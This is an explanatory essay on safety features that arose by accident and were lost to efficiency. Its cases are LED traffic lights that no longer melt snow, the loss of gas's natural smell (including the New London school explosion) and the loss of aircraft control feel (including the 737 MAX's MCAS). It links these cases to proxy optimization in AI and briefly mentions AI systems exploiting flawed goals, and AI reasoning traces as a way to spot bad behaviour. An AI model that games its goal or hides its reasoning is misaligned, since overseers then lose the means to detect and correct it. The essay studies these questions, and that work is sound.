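# Accidental Safety Properties Lost to Efficiency: Historical Cases and the Legibility of AI Reasoning

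## What an accidental safety property is and why efficiency removes it

An accidental safety property is a feature of a technology that protects people even though it arose as a side effect and was never a design requirement. The heat of old traffic lights is a small, well-documented example. Incandescent bulbs waste most of their electricity as heat, and in winter that heat melted snow off the lens. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) give the same signal with about 90 percent less energy, but they leave the lens cold, so in some storms wet snow covers it until drivers cannot see which light is on.

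### The traffic signal

Cities had sound reasons to switch. Wisconsin was saving about $750,000 a year on energy, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Money-saving LED traffic lights can't melt snow*, and LEDs the state had installed seven years earlier still worked, whereas most incandescent bulbs need replacing every 12 to 18 months. The federal Energy Policy Act of 2005 also favored LEDs by setting minimum efficiency standards for signal modules. That year the Institute of Transportation Engineers, a professional body, issued a specification for LED signals that covered brightness, wiring, dust and blowing rain. But Noyce (2014), in *Traffic Signal LED Module Specification Workshop and Informational Report for Snow Conditions*, pointed out to the US Federal Highway Administration that the specifications did not require keeping snow off the lens.

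On 6 April 2009, in Oswego, Illinois, wind blew snow over a red light. A pickup driver went through it and hit Lisa Richter, 34, as she turned left on a green signal. She died, and four other people were injured. *Energy-saving stoplights endanger drivers* (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2010) reports that a local detective was willing to bet a clear signal would have prevented the crash, though nobody can test that now. Authorities in other cold states blamed snow-covered LEDs for dozens more collisions.

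Drivers are supposed to treat an unreadable signal as a stop sign. But wind often covers the lenses on only one or two approaches, according to Caltrans' *Self De-Icing LED Signals*. Richter could see a green light and had no reason to suspect that the oncoming driver's signal was unreadable.

Noyce records that heavy storms partly covered incandescent lenses too, and that ice formed on lamps that had stayed dark for a long time. *LED Traffic Lights Have A Winter Problem The Old Bulbs Never Did* (Stark, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the difference in its title, but it confirms that the LED problem remained seventeen years after Oswego.

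The first fixes were makeshift. Wisconsin sent out workers with brooms, and St. Paul, Minnesota, cleared its lenses with air compressors. Other agencies tried de-icing fluid, lens covers and scoop-shaped visors. CBS News reported that Colorado bought 94 cone-shaped attachments that one of its employees had developed in his garage. The Transportation Pooled Fund, through which American states share research costs, estimates that manual cleaning and de-icing add about $30.60 per light per year. A more thorough fix is to restore the heat deliberately. *Self-de-icing LED Signal* (Cai, Schrock and Fitzsimmons, 2022) describes a seven-state project to build a signal that uses heat from its own diodes to warm the lens. The signal was still in field trials thirteen years after the Oswego crash.

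Aircraft lost the same heat by-product when they switched to LED landing lights. US regulators found that these lights take about 20 minutes to warm enough to begin melting ice that can cut their light output by a third, according to AIN's *FAA Cautions On LED Landing Light Icing* (2021).

None of this settles whether the switch was a mistake. *Safety Evaluation of Converting Traffic Signals from Incandescent to Light-Emitting Diodes* (Srinivasan, Carter and colleagues, 2013), a Federal Highway Administration before-and-after study, followed 282 intersections in Charlotte, North Carolina. The researchers used past crashes, traffic volumes and the trend at 3,375 intersections with stop signs to estimate how many crashes the sites would have had with the old bulbs. Across all sites they expected about 2,523 crashes and counted 2,510. Rear-end crashes at four-leg intersections fell by 17 percent,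 a statistically significant drop. There were 938 crashes with injuries or deaths, somewhat more than the roughly 875 expected, but the excess was not significant at either three-leg or four-leg sites.

Two earlier studies had found increases of 71 and 47 percent, but each covered only eight converted intersections. The Charlotte result is much more reliable, but it comes from a southern city where snow is uncommon and includes no separate figure for snowstorms. We can therefore infer little from it about Green Bay, Wisconsin, where one storm in December 2009 affected all 107 signalized intersections. Wisconsin had seen the crashes but kept its LEDs because its officials thought the benefits were larger. For most places, they were probably right.

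### Four tests and four kinds of protection

A by-product is any effect of a design that its makers were not aiming for. Most by-products have nothing to do with safety, and many safety features that companies later cut were deliberate. Four tests distinguish accidental safety properties from both, and the lamp passes them with one reservation.

1. It was not a stated requirement. The signal specifications left snow out.
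2. Safety depended on it. Here the reservation applies, since the heat sometimes failed and drivers had a fallback rule.
3. A change made for efficiency removed it. Agencies bought LEDs to save energy and maintenance.
4. The loss can be documented. Noyce lists storms, dates and places, and police attributed a death to one of them.

Accidental safety properties can protect people in several ways. The smell of leaking coal gas warned people to get out. The lamp's heat prevented a hazard by keeping snow from building up. A thick timber floor gives people more time in a fire, and a paper ledger leaves evidence for whoever checks it. One feature can protect in two of these ways. The written reasoning of AI models, for example, may both warn of bad behaviour and leave a trace of it.

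The form affects how quickly anyone notices the loss. People notice a missing block in the next storm, but missing evidence can go unnoticed until someone looks for it in a dispute, perhaps years later. The form also affects the choice of substitute, meaning a device or procedure added on purpose to do what the by-product did. A broom can replace heat on a lens, for example, but replacing a smell takes a different sort of device.

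### Why optimization removes what its goal omits

Optimization pressure is the repeated selection of designs for stated goals such as cost, speed or score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how this pressure affects everything the goal leaves out. The paper is about AI systems, but its mathematics applies to any optimizer with an incomplete goal.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), all of which people value. True utility U(s) and cost C(s) are both continuous and rise with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a floor, sᵢ ≥ bᵢ. The optimizer has no access to U and is instead given a proxy Ũ, which rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. It moves through possible states until Ũ is as high as possible.

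The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state s*, then s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some resources. The optimizer could then raise Ũ by spending them on an attribute that Ũ includes, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a lamp has 90 units of power to divide between light (ℓ), heat at the lens (h) and electricity saved (e), so that ℓ + e + h ≤ 90 and none of the three can be negative. The buyer counts only light and savings, Ũ = ℓ + e. The town actually values U = ℓ + e + w√h, where w grows with the amount of wet snow and the square root reflects that the first bit of heat does most of the melting.

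| Lamp | ℓ | e | h | Ũ | U in a town with some snow (w = 6) | U in a snowier town (w = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 9 | 0 | 81 | 9 | 63 | 117 |
| LED | 9 | 81 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| LED keeping a little heat | 9 | 72 | 9 | 81 | 99 | 117 |
| LED keeping more heat | 9 | 45 | 36 | 54 | 90 | 126 |

The highest proxy score is 90. Several splits of light and savings reach it, all with h = 0, as the theorem requires. The buyer's proxy score rises from 9 to 90 in both towns. True value rises from 63 to 90 in the first town and falls from 117 to 90 in the second, but the buyer can't tell the towns apart from the proxy figures. In each town, some lamp that kept part of its heat would have had a higher true value than both the old bulb and the plain LED, but the buyer passes over it because its proxy score is lower than the LED's.

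(Real LEDs turn about 70 percent of their electricity into heat, by the Transportation Pooled Fund's figure. Very little of it reaches the lens, and that is the only heat the example counts.)

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses resources. Heating the lens uses electricity, so an effort to save electricity will reduce that heat. An optimizer would have no reason to change a by-product that used no resources. Accidental protections are especially vulnerable to efficiency improvements because they use resources and look like waste to anyone who does not know what they do.

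The second theorem concerns how low true utility can fall. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any incomplete proxy and any u, true utility ends up at or below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

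The result depends heavily on that proviso, as the philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Heat at the lens cannot drop below zero, so the damage is limited, and in the first town the trade is a good one. Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, fully optimizing the proxy must end in a loss. Only the snowier town meets the condition, because a lamp without heat is worth at most 90 there, compared with 117 at the start. Whether the condition holds seems the more useful question for the historical cases, because someone can try to answer it before the change. The conference reviewers who accepted the original paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), had similar doubts, and the NeurIPS meta-review lists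 the result's applicability to real settings among them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because somebody has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is to let people revise the goal at intervals, which works only if the world changes slowly compared with the time people need to react. The replacement of traffic signal lamps met this condition poorly. Drivers began complaining soon after the first installations, more than a decade before 2009, yet Wisconsin converted over 90 percent of its state-controlled signal lighting in about seven years, and the engineers and federal officials did not hold their workshop on snow until December 2010.

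The last two rows of the table suggest that stopping short of the maximum can also help. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a comparable result for AI systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces value. They add that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed goal have been benign.

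### Drift under cost pressure

The theorem assumes a single optimizer with a written goal, and most organisations have neither. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, described how a similar loss can happen without anyone deciding on it.

Rasmussen pictures work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the firm goes broke, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first edge, and workers find easier ways to do the job to stay away from the second. People constantly vary how they work in small, random ways, and the two pressures turn this variation into a steady drift towards the third edge. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while someone keeps them going.

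His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules had each cut costs in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. Backup defences made matters worse in one respect, because when several defences overlap, the breach of one has no immediate visible effect, so nobody learns from it and the defences tend to decay together.

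Accidental properties are even harder to protect. A known defence has an owner who may object when its budget shrinks, but nobody at a traffic department was responsible for waste heat. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them, which works only if someone knows where the limits are.

His account is a conceptual model that draws on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which shows that the mechanism is coherent. Accident reports don't show how many firms under the same pressure never drifted far enough to matter.

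### Selection bias

The same difficulty affects any collection of lost safety properties. People write reports when somebody dies, but usually nobody investigates or records the loss of a by-product when it causes no harm, or when the harm is too scattered for anyone to connect it to the change. Recorded cases therefore lean towards the harmful ones, and we cannot use a count of them to estimate how often efficiency makes things more dangerous.

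Even known harm easily drops out of the record. Of the nine agencies that gave Noyce complete answers about snow-covered signals, he had to leave out four (Virginia, Michigan, Winnipeg and Helena) because they had seen the problem but could not say on which dates. This was less of a problem in Charlotte because the city converted all its signalized intersections regardless of crash history, so Srinivasan and colleagues could count those with few crashes as well as those with many.

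## The smell of gas, 1880s to 1937

Nineteenth-century European cities were lit with gas that gasworks made by heating coal in closed vessels. This town gas was mainly hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which have no smell, but it also contained a wide range of sulphur compounds. These gave the gas its typical stink and made leaks easy to detect, according to Tenkrat, Hlincik and Prokes in *Natural gas odorization*. Suppliers therefore did not need to add an odorant (Marcogaz, *Odorisation of natural gas and hydrogen mixtures*, 2021).

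Leaking coal gas could explode, and its carbon monoxide could kill. Anyone who smelled the gas could shut the tap, open a window or leave. People are very sensitive to the smell of sulphur compounds. They can detect several of the odorants now sold at between 0.1 and 1 part per billion in air, so a trace can reveal a leak long before the gas is concentrated enough to burn.

Natural gas is mostly methane, which has no colour or smell. Some wells also yield hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs, but much natural gas contains too little sulphur to smell. Natural gas is also non-toxic (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2018), so replacing coal gas with it removed both a poison and the smell that warned people of leaks, but leaks could still cause explosions.

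### Odorants before 1937

Like natural gas, the earlier fuel known as water gas had no smell. Manufacturers made it by passing steam over hot coke. It had the same two main ingredients as coal gas and was just as poisonous, but it lacked coal gas's telltale stink. In the 1880s the German scientist Von Quaglio proposed adding ethyl mercaptan, a foul-smelling sulphur compound. Tenkrat and colleagues credit him with the first odorization, and Dunn (2016), in *Fuel Gas Odorization*, also dates the practice to that decade. Odorization became common only after the First World War, when many German towns adopted it.

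The US Bureau of Mines studied smells as a way to warn miners. According to Time's *Mine Stench*, a fire at the Granite Mountain shaft in Butte, Montana, had killed 162 men because the warning spread too slowly. In 1918 the Bureau ran experiments at the same shaft. It first tried violet and rose scents, but the men did not flee, so it switched to butyl mercaptan, which smells like garlic. Jones (1954) recalled in *Elimination Of Ethyl Mercaptan Vapor-Air Explosions In Stench Warning Systems* that from 1920 the Bureau advocated stenches for gas-distribution systems as well as for metal mines.

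A leak from a buried pipe is harder to detect because the smell has to get through the soil. Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues (1930), in *Use of Ethyl Mercaptan to Detect Leaks in Natural-Gas Distribution Systems*, accepted an Ohio gas company's invitation to observe this in its networks at Franklin and Middletown. A year later the Bureau published a comparison of warning agents that included eye and nose irritants and chemicals that make people sneeze. Many candidates were too toxic or too corrosive to use. Dunn reports that ethyl mercaptan was the most effective at getting people to complain of leaks, followed by the irritant crotonaldehyde.

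By 1937, then, American engineers had a tested remedy, and many utilities were using it voluntarily. Texas did not require it.

### The New London explosion

The London school stood in the East Texas oilfield, in one of the richest rural school districts in the country. The original design had a central boiler, but during construction the school board chose cheaper gas radiators for the individual rooms (Crump, 2024, *When Natural Gas Had No Smell*). A utility supplied the gas.

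In January 1937 the board switched to a free supply of gas. The Parade Gasoline Company's nearby plant took raw gas from oil wells, cooled it to extract liquid fuel and piped the residue back to the oilfield, where operators burned most of it off. Local homes and businesses often tapped such lines without explicit permission, and the companies usually tolerated it. Crump puts the school's saving at about $250 a month. Maines (2022), in *Texas school explosion of 1937*, puts it at $300, which was the school's entire average gas bill according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society.

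Two bus drivers, a janitor and a welder made the connection. The gas ran through a two-inch pipe with 96 connections to the heaters and burners. The pipe was in the crawl space under the main floor, which ran the length of the building and had only four small vents and two doors. At some point gas began leaking into this space, but nobody knows exactly where or why, because the explosion destroyed the pipework. The Texas Inspection Bureau thought the janitors might have failed to test for leaks or tighten joints, or might have knocked something loose. The sequence resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, since the board saved money at each step and many of its neighbours were already using the same gas.

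Students and teachers complained of headaches in the week before the explosion. On 18 March the superintendent and several board members met to look for the cause. That morning a janitor searched the crawl space and lit a match to see. Nothing happened, so either the leak had not started or the gas was still too thin to burn.

Shortly after three in the afternoon, a teacher in the basement workshop switched on an electric sander, and a spark from the switch ignited the gas. The blast lifted the concrete floor, buckled the walls and brought down the roof. It threw a two-ton slab onto a car 200 feet away. More than 500 people were in the building. Oilfield workers and other rescuers cleared about 2,000 tons of debris in 17 hours.

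In the Bureau of Mines report, *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937*, Parker (1937) counted 280 pupils and 14 teachers dead, a total of 294. The Texas Railroad Commission's history, *Gas Utilities and Pipeline Safety*, gives 293, and the American Oil & Gas Historical Society gives 298. Dunn's figure of 239 is probably 293 with two digits swapped.

Higher totals include people the early counts missed. The Texas Historical Commission's *New London School Explosion* (1989) reproduces the state's historical marker, which gives an estimated 296 immediate deaths and 311 after some of the injured died. The local museum has identified 319 victims. Many families were migrant oil workers, and some parents drove their children's bodies back to their home towns without telling anyone, according to Texas Escapes (2005). The blast also destroyed the school's records, according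 to Texas Public Radio's *Remembering the New London School Explosion* (2012), so an exact count is impossible, but the toll was probably above 300.

### Would a smell have helped?

The investigators blamed the large, poorly ventilated crawl space and the lack of any way to notice a leak. They did not blame the residue gas itself, which exploded in laboratory tests at concentrations of about 4 to 13 percent in air, making it little more dangerous than the utility's gas. H. Oram Smith of the Texas Inspection Bureau wrote in a report that the disaster made clear "the value of a distinctive malodorant in all gas supply systems" (quoted in Elswick, 2007, *Odor now added to natural gas*).

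An odorant would probably have helped. People at the school were already looking for the cause of the headaches, and if gas had been present that morning, the janitor might have smelled it before lighting his match. But if the leak began later, the smell would have had only a few hours to spread from a nearly sealed space into occupied rooms. It would also have had to stand out, because residue gas can have a faint petroleum smell, which Crump thinks would have been almost impossible to notice in a town surrounded by oil wells.

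Texas acted quickly. TXOGA's *The Evolution of the Texas Railroad Commission and its Historic Dedication* (2018) quotes a newspaper report that Representative Fred Knetsch had introduced a bill by 22 March to require a malodorant in gas sold to the public. The legislature passed House Bill 1017, which authorized the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, to make odorization rules. The Commission adopted them on 27 July, 131 days after the explosion. Within months, a Texas manufacturer was selling a device, co-invented by one of the rescuers, that measured liquid odorant into the gas and adjusted the dose as flow and pressure changed.

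The earlier research made this speed possible. The long delay before it came from leaving odorization voluntary, which protected only people whose supplier chose to pay for it. The school had left its supplier and was taking waste gas from a company that was not selling it any, so even a rule requiring utilities to odorize their gas might not have covered the school's gas.

### The one-fifth rule

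Congress gave the federal government authority over gas pipeline safety in 1968, and the federal odorization rule dates from 1970. The rule is a performance standard, which sets a required result and a test for it but leaves the method open. The current text, eCFR's *Odorization of gas*, requires that a person with a normal sense of smell be able to readily detect the gas at one fifth of the lower explosive limit. That limit is the lowest concentration of gas in air that can ignite.

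For methane the limit is about 5 percent, so people must be able to smell the gas at

5% × 1/5 = 1%.

Propane ignites at 2.1 percent, so its threshold under the same rule is 0.42 percent (Kenny, 2021, *Odorant Level Verification Regarding Jurisdictional LPG Systems*). The threshold for the New London residue gas would have been about 0.8 percent.

The fivefold margin gives people time to respond to a leak. Suppose methane leaks at half a cubic metre per hour into an unventilated room of 50 cubic metres and mixes evenly with the air. It reaches 1 percent, when people can reliably smell it, after about an hour, and 5 percent, when it can explode, after about five. That leaves them about four hours, or 24 minutes if the leak is ten times faster. In a real room, the gas may also collect near the ceiling, because it is lighter than air, and become explosive there sooner.

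The rule also determines how much odorant the gas needs. At 1 percent, air has diluted the gas a hundredfold. An odorant that people can just detect at 1 part per billion must therefore make up at least 100 parts per billion of the gas in the pipe, and more if the smell is to be obvious.

Gas with a strong enough smell of its own already complies. Replying to Kentucky's utility regulator, Caldwell (1975), the director of the federal Office of Pipeline Safety, wrote that the company did not have to odorize such gas. It still had to meet the rule's other requirements, including regular sampling. A by-product can therefore still serve as the warning, but somebody has to check it. If the smell weakens when the supply changes, the company has to add enough odorant to make up the difference. Coal gas never had this protection, because suppliers had not promised that it would smell.

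### What the odorant does not solve

Odorant fade happens when gas loses its added smell before it reaches the person who is supposed to notice it. Rust inside a pipe can react with the odorant, pipe walls can absorb it, and soil can strip it from gas that seeps up from a buried main. The gas remains just as explosive. Fade may even leave people worse off than if they had never expected a smell, because they have learned to take odorless air as a sign of safety.

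No single chemical avoids all of these problems. According to Tenkrat and colleagues, tetrahydrothiophene resists oxidation in pipes best but passes poorly through soil. Tert-butyl mercaptan passes through soil well and resists oxidation better than other mercaptans, but it freezes at 1°C, so suppliers have to blend it with something else. Early odorants were even less reliable because many were cheap by-products of refineries and coke works, and their quality varied until synthetic chemicals replaced them after the Second World War.

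The federal rule addresses fade partly through sampling. Operators must use an instrument to find the concentration at which the smell becomes obvious. Some small systems that buy gas from a larger supplier may instead get written confirmation of the odorant level and do "sniff" tests at the far ends of their pipes. These checks can detect fade inside the network but not in the soil above a leak.

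The other weakness is that the rule assumes a normal sense of smell, which some customers lack. Training slides from the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission note that physical condition and masking by other smells can also affect perception. A sleeping person may notice nothing. Companies cannot simply add more odorant, either. A federal interpretation signed by De Leon includes a warning that too many leak complaints make people less concerned when they smell gas.

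Electronic detectors address these weaknesses. A detector measures the gas itself, so it works when the odorant has faded and when nobody in the house is awake or able to smell. Dunn, whose evidence includes tests on propane, concludes that detectors offer "an added level of safety". They are a supplement to the odorant, because each household needs a working detector in the right place, whereas the odorant arrives with the gas and needs no action from the customer.

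### How far the case fits

The smell of coal gas meets the first two of the four tests for an accidental safety property, since nobody had required it and people relied on it to find leaks. The other two tests are harder to meet together. Between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, new pipelines brought natural gas to many parts of the United States, and the old smell disappeared where natural gas replaced manufactured gas. But odorization was well established by then, so customers in those places got an artificial smell instead.

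The New London disaster is the case with documented harm, but the school had not converted from coal gas. It burned raw field gas, and before that it had bought natural gas from a utility. Either the utility had been adding an odorant, in which case the switch removed a deliberate protection, or there was no smell to lose. The disaster is strong evidence of what can happen without a warning, but much weaker evidence that efficiency removed one. Water gas is a better example because a change in manufacturing did remove the smell, but the histories of odorization describe the remedy without giving the number of deaths that preceded it.

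The case also qualifies the earlier argument that an optimizer has no reason to remove a by-product that uses no resources. Such a by-product can still be lost when the process that creates it is replaced. The smell of coal gas cost its makers nothing, but it disappeared when suppliers replaced the fuel.

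## Control forces and shared radio in aircraft, 1950s to 2020s

Pilots of early aircraft could feel their speed in the control column, because cables connected it to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Air pushing on the elevators pulled on the cables, and the pilot felt this as a force on the column. Engineers had installed the cables to move the elevators, and the force the pilot felt was a side effect. Unlike the smell of coal gas, this side effect became a legal requirement while many airliners still had it.

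### Artificial feel and the stick-force rule

The force on the column is roughly

F = G × C × ½ρV² × S × c,

where G is the gearing between column and elevator, ρ is the density of the air, V is the airspeed, and S and c are the elevator's area and width. C is a coefficient that grows as the elevator moves further from its neutral position. For the same movement, doubling the speed quadruples the force. A tight turn or a sharp pull-up needs more elevator, so the force also grows with the load on the wings. This made it hard for a pilot to overstress a fast aircraft by accident.

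Jets became too large and too fast for pilots to control by muscle power, and from the 1950s manufacturers increasingly turned to hydraulics. In a fully powered system, the control column only opens a valve. High-pressure fluid then moves the elevator and holds it against the air, so the pilot feels none of the air's push.

Engineers therefore added artificial feel units. The simplest is a spring, which pushes back harder the further the pilot moves the column but is no stiffer at 400 knots than at 150. Better units stiffen the column as speed rises, using air pressure from a pitot tube, the forward-facing probe that also supplies the airspeed indicator. Some aircraft have a weight on the linkage that pulls against the pilot in a tight turn. These devices restore the feel, but one that relies on a probe will mislead the pilot if the probe is blocked.

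A pilot trims an aircraft by adjusting the tail until the aircraft holds a chosen speed with no force on the column. Under the US certification rule, 14 CFR 25.173, holding a slower speed must then require a pull on the column, and holding a faster one must require a push. The force must change by an average of at least one pound for every six knots. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) dates this wording to October 1965, when airliners such as the Boeing 707 still had unpowered elevators. The Code contained the same text in May 2025.

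Suppose a pilot trims at 250 knots and lets the speed fall to 220. The pull needed to stay there must be about

30 knots ÷ 6 knots per pound = 5 pounds.

Friction can hide a force of that size. EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, an article for amateur aircraft builders, describes an aircraft that needs 5 pounds of pull at 80 knots but has 6 pounds of friction in its controls. If the pilot let go, the stick could stay where it was, and the pilot would lose the warning. The federal rule therefore also limits how far from the trimmed speed an aircraft may settle after the pilot releases the column.

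Because the rule is a performance standard, manufacturers can meet it with a spring or software. On recent 737s, a computer function called the Speed Trim System moves the tail to produce the required force, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the 737 MAX (FAA, 2020).

Some designers deliberately leave out this force. EAA points out that a pilot without it has to watch the airspeed indicator and notice changes in noise and vibration, but never has to retrim. That suits a fighter pilot accelerating by 300 knots towards a target.

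### Uncoupled sidesticks

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, replaced the columns with two small sidesticks that send electrical signals to computers. The computers trim the aircraft automatically, so in normal flight the pilot can tell little about speed from the force on the stick. In exchange, the computers stop the pilot from flying too slowly or pulling too hard.

The A320 also lost two cues that the stick-force rule did not cover. In older airliners a linkage joined the two columns, so each pilot could see and feel what the other was doing. The A320's sidesticks move independently. If both pilots use them at once, the computers add the two inputs, so a full pull on one cancels a full push on the other. The thrust levers also stay still when the automatic thrust system changes engine power, whereas on most other airliners they move and pilots can notice the change in their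 peripheral vision.

Airbus got a simpler and lighter cockpit. A sidestick leaves the instruments in clear view, and because the two sticks are not linked, a jam in one cannot block the other. The thrust levers need no motors because the autothrust does not move them. Boeing nevertheless kept linked columns and moving levers in the 777, its first airliner with electronic flight controls.

The argument over sidesticks intensified after Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with the same arrangement, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. The Flight Safety Foundation summarizes the sequence from the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, making the airspeed readings unreliable. The flight-control system rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust,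 and switched to a mode with fewer protections. While levelling the wings in turbulence, the startled pilot at the controls inadvertently pitched the nose up steeply. The aircraft stalled, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew did not recover although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The captain of Air France 447 was resting, and two first officers were in the cockpit. The junior one was flying, but the senior one sometimes used his own sidestick too. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* finds no sign in the cockpit recording that they clearly agreed who was in control, and argues that the sidestick design was a major contributor to the accident. With linked columns, the senior first officer would have felt his colleague pulling back.

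It is far from certain that this would have saved the aircraft. The investigators' conclusions listed by AVweb concern people and training: the pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude, neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and their cooperation broke down. Linked columns do not guarantee recovery. In 2005 the crew of a West Caribbean Airways MD-82 that had them held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the ground.

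Some later aircraft have active sidesticks, in which motors make each stick follow the other and vary the force that the pilot feels. The Gulfstream G500 business jet, certified in 2018, was an early civil example. The motors substitute for the old linkage while preserving most of the space that sidesticks save.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing chose larger engines that burn less fuel, and had to mount them higher and further forward than on the previous model, the 737 NG. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines tend to push the nose up. The pilot then needs less force on the control column to raise the nose further as the aircraft approaches a stall.

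The FAA says this happened only in small parts of the flight range that airliners do not normally enter, but its rules on manoeuvring, stalls and flight out of trim still required a heavier pull there. The Speed Trim System already ensured that both models met the separate one-pound-per-six-knots rule.

Boeing added another function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to that system. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that carries the elevators. The pilot then had to pull harder to continue the manoeuvre, as the rules required.

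After the crashes, the FAA invited nine foreign regulators to join a panel on the aircraft's certification. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that MCAS changed how the column felt by moving the stabilizer, a powerful control surface normally used to trim the aircraft. The regulations were not written with this use in mind. The panel believes that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would have asked for a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

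MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, when the stabilizer would have moved only

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees.

CBS News reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond, longer than a full movement takes, and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports but did not tell the FAA, which did not require it to.

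Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. During flight tests it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther for the same effect. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update its safety analysis.

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Certification of a modified aircraft concentrated on the changes and the areas they affected. The sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, so they did not receive that scrutiny, even though a bad reading could now cause MCAS to move the stabilizer.

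#### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. A repair shop had miscalibrated its left sensor, which read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, described the sequence to the Senate (Sumwalt, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, 2019). After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed this with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but releasing a switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it began again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered almost every movement, but did not fully counter the last few.

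The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew could work out the problem. It ordered crews to follow a revised version of the existing procedure but did not ground the aircraft type.

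On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off. Its left sensor reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. This crew appears to have used the cutout switches too, but only after MCAS had left the aircraft out of trim. They then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force as speed and the distance from trim increase. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* reported that the wheel did not respond. Decades earlier, 737 pilots had learned in training that the wheel might not respond while they were pulling back on the column.

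The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both, the faulty sensor also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and caused the two sides of the cockpit to display different speeds and altitudes. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing had not considered how so many alerts would affect the pilots' response.

#### The lost column cutout

On earlier 737s, pilots could stop a runaway stabilizer from pushing the nose down simply by pulling back on the column. If they pulled far enough, a switch cut off the nose-down trim command, according to former Boeing flight-controls engineer Peter Lemme's blog, Satcom Guru (2018). Pilots instinctively pull back when the nose drops, so this protection worked before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

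MCAS could not work with that switch active, because it had to move the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, as pilots do in the manoeuvres where the column felt too light. Boeing therefore let MCAS override the switch (Satcom Guru, 2019). In *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), Lemme quotes the international panel's finding that column movement alone had stopped a runaway stabilizer on every earlier Boeing. On the MAX, the pilot also had to use the electric trim within about three seconds.

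Lemme's explanation fits the crashes, since both crews were pulling back. The FAA did not mention the cutout in its list of seven safety issues, but it did list the consequence, that pilots could not counter the stabilizer with the elevators alone after repeated MCAS commands.

The column cutout was a deliberate safeguard, so its loss does not meet the first test for an accidental safety property. It does show that meeting a rule that protects one property can remove another. Boeing used software to restore the control feel required in rare manoeuvres, and that software could override a protection against a different danger. The makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine similarly relied on software in place of hardware safeguards. Some Boeing engineers described to the panel a process that emphasized satisfying individual requirements without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind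 them.

The light column may also have been the smaller danger. The panel saw no unsafe behaviour when it tried tight high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS off, though its session was limited. The FAA later reported that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS. The aircraft still needed MCAS to meet the column force requirement, and Boeing did not propose a replacement.

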